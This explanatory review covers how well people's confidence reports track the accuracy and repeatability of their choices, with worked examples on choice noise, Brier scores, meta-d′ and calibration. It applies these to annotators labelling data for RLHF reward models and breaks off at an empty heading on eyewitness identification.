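# How well people's confidence reports track the reliability of their own choices

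## What are confidence, preference strength and choice noise?

People who choose between two options can usually also say how sure they are of the choice, or how much better they find the option they took. Psychologists study such statements as part of metacognition, the ability to judge one's own judgments. Economists approach the subject through inconsistent choices, because a person who meets the same two options twice often chooses differently the second time, and a theory of preference has to account for that. More recently, AI developers have begun to collect human choices on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

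*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large RLHF projects typically show each comparison only once. A single choice doesn't show whether the annotator would make it again, so an obvious alternative is to ask the annotator. Whether the answer can be trusted depends first on what the annotator is reporting.

### One comparison, five quantities

Suppose an annotator reads a question and two chatbot answers, A and B, and picks A. Her choice records only which answer she prefers. If the form offers "slightly better" and "much better", the box she ticks is a strength label, a coarse measure of how much better she thinks A is. If the form also asks how sure she is that A was the right pick, her reply is a confidence report. Strength and confidence can differ. She may be certain that A is only slightly better, because the answers differ only in a typo. Or she may suspect,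 without being sure, that B has a drug dose wrong, which would make A much better.

The remaining two quantities are frequencies, measured by collecting more answers. Repeat agreement is the share of pairs on which the annotator makes the same choice when she sees the pair again some days later, with her first answer hidden. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same pair the same label.

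In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored personal memories and one without. They used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). About a third of the preferences changed, even though the participants were judging concrete answers to their own questions.

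### The logistic choice model

The usual way to describe such behaviour gives each answer a value to the annotator, written u, and lets the choice depend on the value difference Δu = u(A) − u(B):

P(A over B) = σ(βΔu), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and large positive differences give probabilities close to 100%. The factor β is the precision, the inverse of choice noise. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that as β approaches zero, the values stop mattering and each option becomes equally likely, and that as β approaches infinity, the person always chooses the better option.

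With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In its original form, every object has a positive "strength" γ (different from the preference strength above), and object i beats object j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) sets u = log γ to get the logistic version, and notes that adding the same constant to every u changes no prediction because only differences in u matter.

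*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also builds the model, starting from assumptions about noise. Each time a person chooses, each answer has a momentary value, which is its lasting value plus a random draw, and the person picks the answer with the highest momentary value. The choice noise is the spread of those draws. If the draws follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities match the logistic formula exactly.

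### Why choices alone cannot give the noise level

Suppose one annotator has Δu = 1.39 and β = 1. A second sees half the difference between the answers but is twice as precise, with Δu = 0.69 and β = 2. The product βΔu is the same for both, up to rounding, so they behave the same way. The third row of the table shows the first annotator with twice the precision and the same Δu.

| Value difference Δu | Precision β | Product βΔu | Choices of A | Two choices match |
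|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 1.38 | 80% | 68% |
| 1.39 | 2 | 2.78 | 94% | 89% |

More data would not separate β from Δu. A million repetitions would pin down the 80% to several decimal places, but that percentage determines only the product, βΔu = 1.39. In his note, Bierlaire makes the same point about models in which value is a weighted sum of attributes. The data identify only the products of the scale and the weights, so analysts commonly set the scale to 1. He warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified.

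The same problem arises without the logistic curve. Fang and colleagues prove that when noise is normally distributed, multiplying every value and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same problem for players in competitive games.

If an annotator's β stays constant, her choice rates still show the relative sizes of her value differences. A pair on which she picks the better answer 94% of the time has about twice the value difference of a pair on which she does so 80% of the time, whatever β is. But the rates don't provide a unit for comparing her value differences with another annotator's, or with her own on an afternoon when she is tired.

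All of this assumes a shape for the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without some such assumption, choices do not reveal even the direction of a preference. If an annotator momentarily values A 0.5 above B on four occasions in five, and 3 below B on the fifth, she picks A 80% of the time, yet on average she values A 0.2 less than B. Symmetric noise would rule this out, but nobody can check the symmetry from choices, because they don't reveal the momentary values. The paper uses response times instead. People decide faster when the difference in value is large, so if the rare choices of B are slow, the differences in favour of B were not large.

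Every way of separating β from Δu uses information from outside the choices. Fang and colleagues label each answer by whether its quality clears a lower threshold and whether it clears a higher one, and prove that these two labels are enough to recover both the values and the noise. Researchers can also have people rate each option separately and treat the difference in ratings as Δu. *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* (2020) fits a logistic curve of this kind to each participant's choices and reports an average slope of 0.077 per rating point. At that slope, people choose the higher-rated option about 80% of the time when the ratings differ by 18 points. But because the slope measures precision per rating point, it can be compared between two people only if they use the rating scale in the same way.

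### Repeat agreement

If the annotator picks A with probability p, and her two choices are independent, they match when both fall on A or both fall on B:

repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, repeat agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This is only 18 percentage points above the minimum of 50%, which occurs at p = 0.5. Since p depends only on βΔu, so does repeat agreement. Low repeat agreement may therefore mean that the annotator is noisy (small β) or that the pair is close (small Δu).

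The worked example uses the 68% repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but that figure is an average over many pairs, so the participants need not have had p = 0.8 on each one. The average would also have been 68% if they had been certain about 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the other 64%. With only 75 comparisons, the plausible range is roughly 57% to 78%, even ignoring that they came from just ten people. The participants also answered on a five-point scale, where a move to "about the same" presumably counts as a failure to repeat, and the two-option formula doesn't allow for that answer. The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent, but someone who remembers the first answer will repeat it too often, and someone whose taste has since changed will repeat it too seldom.

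### Correct, repeatable, shared

In the model, a choice is "right" if it picks the option the person values more. Correctness in the ordinary sense is judged against an answer that doesn't depend on the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) describes the Linda problem. Linda is 31, outspoken, and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Is she more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A person may well give the same answer next week, and most other people may agree with it, but it is still wrong.

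*Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) reports that confidence rises with the popularity of an answer, so it correlates positively with accuracy on questions where the popular answer is right and negatively where the popular answer is wrong.

Reliability, by contrast, can be measured without an answer key. It has two forms, repeatability within a person and consensus between people, and very different mixtures of the two can produce the same figures. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer A and the other 20% always prefer B. Two annotators drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, the same rate at which our single noisy annotator agrees with herself, but in this population everyone's repeat agreement is 100%. The apparent noise in the pooled data is a difference of taste. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices cannot separate the two. As Fang and colleagues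 observe, it accounts for disagreement by shrinking the gap between the scores of A and B.

An annotator can give highly repeatable answers without measuring the intended quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant something else. Her answers will be stable and sincere even though she is judging the wrong quality.

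A plain preference, such as pen or pencil, has no correct answer, so confidence in it can only concern how reliably the person would make the same choice. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (Koriat, Undorf and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea with a model in which a person calls up a handful of considerations, picks the option that most of them support, and feels more confident the more those considerations agree. Confidence then amounts to an estimate of how likely the person is to choose the same way next time. The leading theory in the study of perception and decision instead defines confidence as the subjective probability that the decision is correct. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (2020) tests this theory, for which the evidence is mixed. People comparing chatbot answers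 may have to judge both matters of fact, such as which answer has the drug dose right, and matters that mostly have no correct answer, such as which has the kinder tone.

### What each report would have to measure

Kaufmann and colleagues define preference strength as the difference in utility between two options, Δu. A perfect strength label would give this difference. In their example, someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices alone don't show which preference is stronger.

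A perfect confidence report would give the probability that the choice is right. In the model, this is σ(β|Δu|), which equals 80% for both annotators in the worked example. Real reports can fall short of this in calibration (whether stated percentages match how often choices are right) or in resolution (whether confidence is higher for right choices than for wrong ones).

Neither of these is β. The two annotators would report identical confidence although one is twice as precise as the other. Their strength labels would differ, but in a misleading direction, since the more precise annotator is the one with the weaker preference. And confidence would go up and down from pair to pair with Δu even if β never moved. Only the two perfect reports together would do it:

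β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / |Δu|

where p is the reported confidence. With p = 0.8 the numerator is 1.39, and dividing by 1.39 or 0.69 gives back the precisions of 1 and 2. The catch is the denominator. "Slightly better" is not a number of units of value, and the formula works only if it becomes one and means the same for everybody.

### What goes wrong when the assumed noise is wrong

RLHF developers mostly treat β as a constant, as Horter and colleagues note. If β really is the same everywhere, a wrong constant does limited harm, because it rescales every inferred value difference by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, a developer who assumes β = 1 when the truth is 2 will double every difference, inferring 1.39 where the real one is 0.69.

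A reward model that assumes the same β for everyone can rank options wrongly when β varies between annotators. Suppose two annotators share the same values, but one is careful (β = 2) and the other is hurried (β = 1). The careful one compares A with B, where A is worth 0.69 more, and picks A 80% of the time. The hurried one compares C with B, where C is worth 1.00 more, and picks C 73% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both will score A 1.39 above B and C only 1.00 above B, so it will rank A over C even though C is worth more.

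Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used simulations to measure how much assuming the wrong β harms reward learning. The simulations used small grid worlds in which the reward depends on the colours of the cells. One learner assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave feedback on rewards already given to the learner. When the feedback was very noisy, the second learner did much better than the first and came close to one that was given the true β.

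Overestimating β hurt more than underestimating it, because a learner that assumes too high a β will change its estimates a lot to explain a single slip as a real preference. The probability of choosing an option worth 1 unit less is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5.

The assumed noise also affects which question to ask next, because a learner that chooses its own queries picks the ones with the most expected information. Ghosal and colleagues found that full demonstrations of a task were more informative than comparisons when people were precise, but less informative when people were noisy, so a wrong β leads the learner to choose the wrong kind of query. In a test with only seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the interface made hard to give, and helped most clearly when the learner chose its own queries. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because participants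 answered those almost perfectly. The 68% repeat agreement suggests that comparing two long chatbot answers is harder.

Calibration phases and repeated questions take up annotators' time, and chatbot answers rarely have a known reward to calibrate against. Horter and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced each choice, and they lower β as that likelihood rises. This adjustment reflects how trustworthy a choice is rather than how noisy it is, since people can be very consistent in a bias. A confidence report would be cheaper than any of these methods because it adds only one click per comparison.

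## How is the match between confidence and accuracy measured?

Asking people how confident they are is useful only if they report more confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. Checking this requires questions with known answers, so the standard measures come from fields that have them, mainly weather forecasting and laboratory studies of perception.

### The Brier score

A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on a single day. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasters over many days, by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For confidence reports the score is

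Brier score = average of (f − c)²

where f is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an annotator answers 100 factual questions, each with two options, and gives her confidence as either 90% or 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Sum of squared errors |
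|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12.0 |

The errors add up to 20.5, so her score is 0.205. This figure mixes the difficulty of the questions with both calibration and resolution. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a simpler form:

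Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

0.205 = 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right answers. Here uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also the score she would have got by saying 70% every time. Resolution is the squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, averaged over all answers. Her accuracy was 80% when she said 90% and 60% when she said 60%, each 10 points from 70%, so resolution is 0.01. Miscalibration is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the accuracy at that level, averaged in the same way. She was 10 points off when she said 90% and 0 points off when she said 60%, so miscalibration is 0.005.

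Siegert's version shows how much each part changes the score. Replacing every "90%" with 80%, the share she actually got right, lowers her score from 0.205 to 0.200, and this improvement of 0.005 is the miscalibration. The corrected reports score 0.01 better than a constant report of 70%, and that difference is the resolution. Other people can therefore correct poor calibration afterwards, if they have enough data to learn that her "90%" means 80%. They can't correct poor resolution this way, because if she had been right 70% of the time at both levels, relabelling the levels would not have added any resolution.

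A person can have the highest possible resolution and still be poorly calibrated. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) imagine a person who gets 60% of questions right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her confidence is always higher when she is right, so her resolution is at its maximum of 0.24. Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would raise it further, but under Murphy's formula they would not. Her Brier score is 0.262, which is worse than if she had reported 50% every time.

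Fleming and Lau define "metacognitive bias" as the tendency to report high confidence, all else being equal. Its simplest measure is a person's average confidence. A squared-error (quadratic) score can largely reflect this bias. In *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, such a score of people's confidence reports correlated at 0.77 with their confidence bias. Rescaling the reports before scoring them reduced the correlation to 0.31.

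Small samples also make people look worse calibrated than they are. Even a perfectly calibrated annotator will rarely get exactly 45 out of 50 right when she says 90%, and because the formula squares the gaps, chance gaps in either direction raise her measured miscalibration. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard decomposition overestimates miscalibration. It proposes a version with smaller errors and shows that no unbiased one exists. In the worked example, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated annotator an average miscalibration of 0.0033, about two thirds of the 0.005 found there. With 20 answers at each level instead of 50, the average would be 0.008.

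### Measuring the choice: d′

To reach the maximum resolution of 0.21, a person would have to know exactly which of her answers were wrong, and if she knew that, she would have changed them. Signal detection theory provides a fairer standard for judging her resolution of 0.01, based on what she could have known from the evidence behind her choices.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two squares appear for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and the participant says which has more. The theory treats her impression as a single number, positive if it favours the right-hand square and negative if it favours the left. The same display gives a different number each time, because perception is noisy. The numbers form one bell curve when the right-hand square has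 more dots and another when the left-hand square does. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime").

Researchers estimate it from her answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a participant says "right" when the right-hand square has more dots, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says it when that square doesn't. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, and d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). A hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30% give 0.52 − (−0.52), or a d′ of about 1.05, while guessing gives 0. If she leans towards saying "right", both rates go up, but d′ stays the same.

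Like the product βΔu in the logistic model, d′ can be high because the task is easy or because the person is precise.

### Measuring the report: the type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists call the choice a type 1 decision, and the judgment of whether that choice was right a type 2 decision. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that the person gave with high confidence. The type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the person gave with high confidence. In the worked example, the annotator was highly confident in 40 of her 70 right answers, a hit rate of 57%, and in 10 of her 30 wrong answers, a false-alarm rate of 33%.

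A scale with more levels gives more such pairs. On a four-point scale, an analyst can count ratings of 2 and above as high, then only 3 and 4, then only 4. The analyst then plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cut-off and joins the points to get the type 2 ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and an area of 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one. The annotator's area is 0.62.

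This area depends only on the order of the ratings. It would be the same if she had said 80% instead of 90% throughout, so it measures resolution but not calibration. Fleming and Lau recommend it over a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, which bias can distort. For example, a shy person who rates nearly everything "low" may have a poor correlation despite being able to spot errors.

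However, the area depends on accuracy. When someone is guessing, she is right only by chance and cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, so her area would be 0.5 however good she is at judging herself. An annotator with easy questions will therefore tend to look more self-aware than one with hard questions.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The usual correction starts from an imaginary person who bases her confidence on exactly the evidence that drove her choice. The further the evidence lies from the point where she would switch answers, the more confident she is. Her d′ and any leaning towards one answer fully determine her type 2 ROC curve. A higher d′ gives a higher curve, and the curves do not overlap. Researchers can therefore use a real person's confidence ratings to find meta-d′, the d′ at which the imaginary person would have produced the same curve.

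M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Fleming and Lau call the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ (the M-ratio) metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the choices allows. They interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence has been lost by the time the person rates her confidence. For example, someone with a d′ of 1.5 gets about 77% of answers right if she has no bias toward either answer. With an M-ratio of 0.7, her meta-d′ is 1.05, so her ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal rater who gets 70% right.

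The annotator in the worked case does very well by this standard. Assuming all her questions were equally hard and she favored neither option, her d′ is 1.05 and her meta-d′ is 1.00, which gives an M-ratio of 0.95. An ideal rater who matched her accuracy and also used "high" half the time would be right on about 80% of the high-confidence answers and 60% of the rest, which is almost exactly how she did. Her resolution was low because the questions were hard for her, and many of her errors came from evidence that strongly favored the wrong option.

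### Metacognitive noise

One explanation for an M-ratio below 1 is metacognitive noise, which is random variation that affects confidence reports but not choices. An annotator might have the same evidence twice and pick the same answer, but report 90% confidence one time and 60% the other because her standard for 90% has shifted. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, uses a model of this kind, in which the thresholds between confidence levels vary randomly from trial to trial.

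A person can choose very consistently (a high β) and still give erratic confidence reports, so a low M-ratio is not evidence that her choices are noisy.

Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, write the confidence report, on a scale from 0 to 100, as a sum:

confidence = 100 × probability of being right + personal bias + noise

One model compares a person's confidence with their probability of being right, which it estimates from the person's ability and the difficulty of the question. The model includes a personal bias, which captures steady over- or underconfidence, and noise, whose spread shows how erratic the reports are. Unlike meta-d′, it also works for questions with more than two options. In one experiment, 78 students answered four-option questions on general knowledge and on pictures they had seen earlier. Students whose confidence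 followed their probability of being right more closely on one task tended to show the same on the other, but this was unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly. A second experiment with a different task gave weak support for these results.

Some researchers have interpreted metacognitive noise as evidence that a separate mental system produces confidence. Zheng and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that judging how strong the evidence is introduces more noise than judging which way it points. Their 319 participants rated their confidence in one condition of the dots task. In the other conditions they gave no ratings, but a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or would earn three times as many points. Going against such a cue makes sense only when the evidence for the other side is strong, so these choices required the same kind of fine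 judgment as a confidence rating. The estimated noise was similar in all conditions. Strength labels also require a judgment of degree, so they may well carry similar noise, although an experiment with dots cannot show whether they do.

### How dependable the measures are

Rahnev tested 17 measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. All six datasets involved two-choice perceptual tasks, and the analyses included 10 to 484 people per dataset. Five of the measures don't adjust for accuracy: meta-d′, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, two correlations (gamma and phi), and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Ten more adjust these five for accuracy, either by dividing by the value that signal detection theory predicts, as the M-ratio does, or by subtracting it. The last two, meta-noise and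 meta-uncertainty, come from explicit models of how errors arise in confidence judgments.

Rahnev tested whether the measures respond to self-knowledge by altering the confidence ratings in a small share of trials, lowering them by one point where the answer was right and raising them by one point where it was wrong. Every measure fell. In one dataset, the average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. But altering 2% lowered the measures by only a third of the standard deviation of their random fluctuation when each score was based on 50 trials, compared with about one standard deviation when it was based on 400.

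The table shows his results for unwanted influences as Cohen's d, which is the size of a difference measured in standard deviations. The last column shows how well scores from different days agree, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measures | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence | Agreement between days, 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unadjusted | +1.34 to +2.95 | −0.61 to +0.81 | at most 0.75 |
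| Five ratios | −0.39 to −0.11 | 0.00 to +0.42 | below 0.5 (M-ratio: 0.42) |
| Five differences | −0.58 to −0.30 | +0.10 to +0.43 | below 0.5 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | below 0.5 |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | +0.27 | below 0.5 |

Task difficulty has a very large effect on the unadjusted measures. Adjusting them by division removes most of this effect but overcorrects slightly, and adjusting them by subtraction overcorrects more. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which in theory does not depend on bias, rose by half a standard deviation when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. A tendency to favour one answer had little effect on any measure, but that result comes from only ten people.

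Rahnev assessed reliability in two ways. Split-half reliability compares a score from the odd-numbered trials with one from the even-numbered trials. Across the 17 measures, it averaged 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.97 with 400. Test–retest reliability, which compares scores from different days, was much lower. For the M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. Only the five unadjusted measures exceeded 0.5, and Rahnev suspects that they are stable because accuracy is, since d′ reached 0.84.

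Some of the split-half figures look too high. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.42 should raise its reliability to about 0.6, well short of 0.86. And if 100 trials had removed most of the random error, the M-ratio's agreement between days should not have nearly doubled when the number of trials rose from 100 to 400. The M-ratio's low test–retest figures probably reflect both real changes from day to day and sampling error. They also come from a single dataset, in which 70 people judged online whether a display held more X's or O's, though Rahnev notes a similar result from an independent study of 25 people.

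Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found lower split-half reliability for the M-ratio in a much wider selection from the same database. (He calls it test–retest reliability, but both halves came from the same experiment.) With fewer than 400 trials per half, the correlation was 0.6 or less, and a person's M-ratio in one half was no closer to their own M-ratio in the other half than to the group average. Rahnev attributes the difference from his own results to experiments that mix several conditions. That makes Guggenmos's figures more relevant to annotation, where some pairs of answers are harder to compare than others.

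In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, Guggenmos also found implausible M-ratios, with 4% negative and 10% above 1.5. He recommends using at least 400 trials and a task on which people get about 80% right, because the ratio's denominator, d′, is close to zero when accuracy is near chance. Among studies with at least 400 trials, the average reliability was 0.83 when people gave their choice and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

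The M-ratio is also not fully independent of accuracy. It fell slightly as d′ rose, by 0.08 per unit, and Guggenmos largely reproduced this pattern in simulations by adding metacognitive noise to an otherwise ideal rater. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) simulated six accounts of how people form confidence. Only one left the M-ratio unaffected by accuracy, by a bias towards one answer and by the thresholds for high confidence. Under the others, the distortion ranged from negligible to very large. Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default because none of the 16 alternatives clearly outperformed it, but he warns against assuming that a value below 1 means evidence was lost.

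### One annotator and a few dozen labels

Suppose an AI developer includes 40 test questions with known answers in an annotator's work, and her results have the same proportions as in the worked case. She gets 28 right, 16 of them with high confidence, and 12 wrong, 4 of them with high confidence, so her M-ratio is again 0.95. If she had been highly confident in two more of her wrong answers, her M-ratio would have been about 0.3, which would suggest hardly any insight into her errors. If she had been highly confident in two fewer, it would have been about 1.7, which would suggest more insight than her evidence allows.

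In real annotation, some pairs are obviously easy and others obviously hard, so an annotator can get a high M-ratio just by being confident on the easy ones. Rahnev and Guggenmos both warn that mixing difficulty levels inflates the measure. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which labels to trust, because recognising a hard pair is useful. But the score depends on which pairs the annotator happened to get, so it can't be used to rank her against a colleague who saw different ones.

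Calibration is only slightly easier to measure. If she got 16 of 20 right when she reported 90% confidence, she may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. Her overall accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 82%, so an average confidence of 75% could be too high or too low.

A few dozen labels are enough to measure only average confidence well. Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, resampled data from 103 studies with 6,000 participants and found that average confidence stabilises after roughly 50 trials. In Rahnev's data, its agreement between days was above 0.86 even with 50 trials. A developer can therefore learn fairly quickly that one annotator says "very sure" more often than another, but learning whether her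 confidence is justified takes much longer.

Statistical pooling improves estimates for groups more than for individuals. The method in *HMeta-d* estimates everyone's M-ratio together and pulls extreme values towards the group, but Guggenmos found that this did not noticeably improve reliability in real data. Pooling the answers themselves helps more. Fifty annotators who each answer 40 test questions provide 2,000 answers, enough to estimate a shared calibration curve to within a few percentage points. The curve applies to an individual annotator only if they use the confidence scale as the others do.

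## How well does confidence track accuracy when there is a right answer?

In most experiments with known answers, people are right more often when they feel more confident. The size of this difference and the gap between people's stated confidence and their actual accuracy both depend on the task. Most of the evidence comes from studies of perception, general knowledge and eyewitness identification.

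### Perceptual decisions

*The Confidence Database* (Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, 2020) combines 145 datasets with 8,787 participants and almost 4 million trials. Of these datasets, 89 are from perceptual tasks and 27 are from memory tests. Accuracy rose with confidence for about 94% of the 4,768 participants the researchers checked.

The other 293 people tended to be right less often when they were more confident. For about a third of them, the estimate is unreliable because they completed fewer than 50 trials, scored below 55%, or gave the same rating almost every time. The remaining 197 had none of these problems, but chance can also make a weak positive relationship look negative in a test of ordinary length. An AI developer can therefore expect nearly all annotators' confidence ratings to carry some information on tasks like these.

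In perceptual experiments, the average M-ratio is usually somewhat below 1, so the ratings reflect most of the evidence behind the choice. Confident choices also tend to be fast. Across 4,089 people, Rahnev and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.24 between confidence and response time, with large differences between people.

Some experimenters avoid rating scales. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, participants made two perceptual decisions and then picked the one they thought more likely to be right. The decisions they picked followed the stimulus more closely than the ones they didn't. On a rating scale, one person might say "very sure" where another would say "fairly sure". This method avoids that problem because each person only compares two of their own decisions.

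### General knowledge

A typical calibration study asks questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities is larger. Participants choose one and give the probability that they are right, from 50% to 100%. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, about 75% when they say 90%, and about 80% when they say they are certain. People were willing to bet money on these statements of certainty.

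Resolution here is better than calibration. Accuracy rose by 15 points between the 70% and 90% confidence levels, so answers with the higher rating were more often correct, but the rating overstated their accuracy.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but their resolution, meaning how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as the non-experts'. They were also at least as confident in their wrong answers. A developer who hires specialists as annotators may therefore get more correct labels, but the specialists' confidence may be no better at identifying the incorrect ones.

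### The hard–easy effect

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether European or Asian children had made a set of drawings. The participants were right 53% of the time, little better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. Overconfidence shrank as questions became easier. Confidence matched accuracy best when people got around 80% of the answers right, and on very easy questions they were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect.

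The obvious interpretation is that people don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. Critics have argued that part of the effect comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse the answers.

In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting pointed out that quiz writers like surprising answers. A rule of thumb that usually works, such as guessing that the more famous city is larger, fails more often on such questions than in everyday life. They compared ordinary quiz questions with questions about pairs of randomly sampled large German cities. People were right about 53% of the time on the quiz questions, with an average confidence of about 67%, and about 72% of the time on the city questions, with an average confidence of about 71%.

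Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in the reports can also look like a bias. Suppose an annotator knows her exact chance of being right on each of 300 questions but reports it carelessly. Her chance is 60% on 100 of them, 75% on another 100, and 90% on the rest. She mistakenly reports 75% on a quarter of the 60% questions and a quarter of the 90% questions. On the 75% questions, she reports 60% a quarter of the time and 90% another quarter of the time.

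She will then say "90%" on 100 questions, but on 25 of them her real chance of being right is 75%, so she will get only about 86% right. When she says "60%", she will get about 64% right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, yet she looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

Sorting tests by how well people did creates a similar illusion. Someone who has a 70% chance of being right on each of 20 questions, and says 70% every time, will get 14 right on average but could easily get 12 or 16 by chance. A score of 12 would make her seem 10 points overconfident on a hard test, while a score of 16 would make her seem 10 points underconfident on an easy one.

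Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in 2000 that little of the hard–easy effect survives once researchers correct for such artefacts. Their conclusion may be too strong for the children's drawings, since the noise would have to be very large to lift average confidence to 68% among people who were close to guessing. For a developer, "90%" overstates the chance of a correct answer whether the cause is bias or careless reporting. Warning annotators about overconfidence might reduce a bias, but it would not reduce careless reporting.

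### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three meanings of "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one actually did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. It is unrelated to the precision β of the choice model. Researchers often test for overprecision by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of a river. People tend to give ranges that are much too narrow.

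Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. A student who senses it went badly may guess that she scored 3. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 4. She overestimates her score but places herself below average. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score but thinks she beat them. Moore and Healy attribute this reversal to people's imperfect knowledge of their own results and even poorer knowledge of everyone else's.

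A confidence report about a single choice cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because an annotator who is too sure that she picked the right answer is both overrating her performance and holding a belief too firmly. Measuring overplacement requires a different question, such as whether she thinks she is more accurate than her colleagues. Her answer is a poor guide to whether her 90% confidence in a choice is too high.

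### Eyewitness identification

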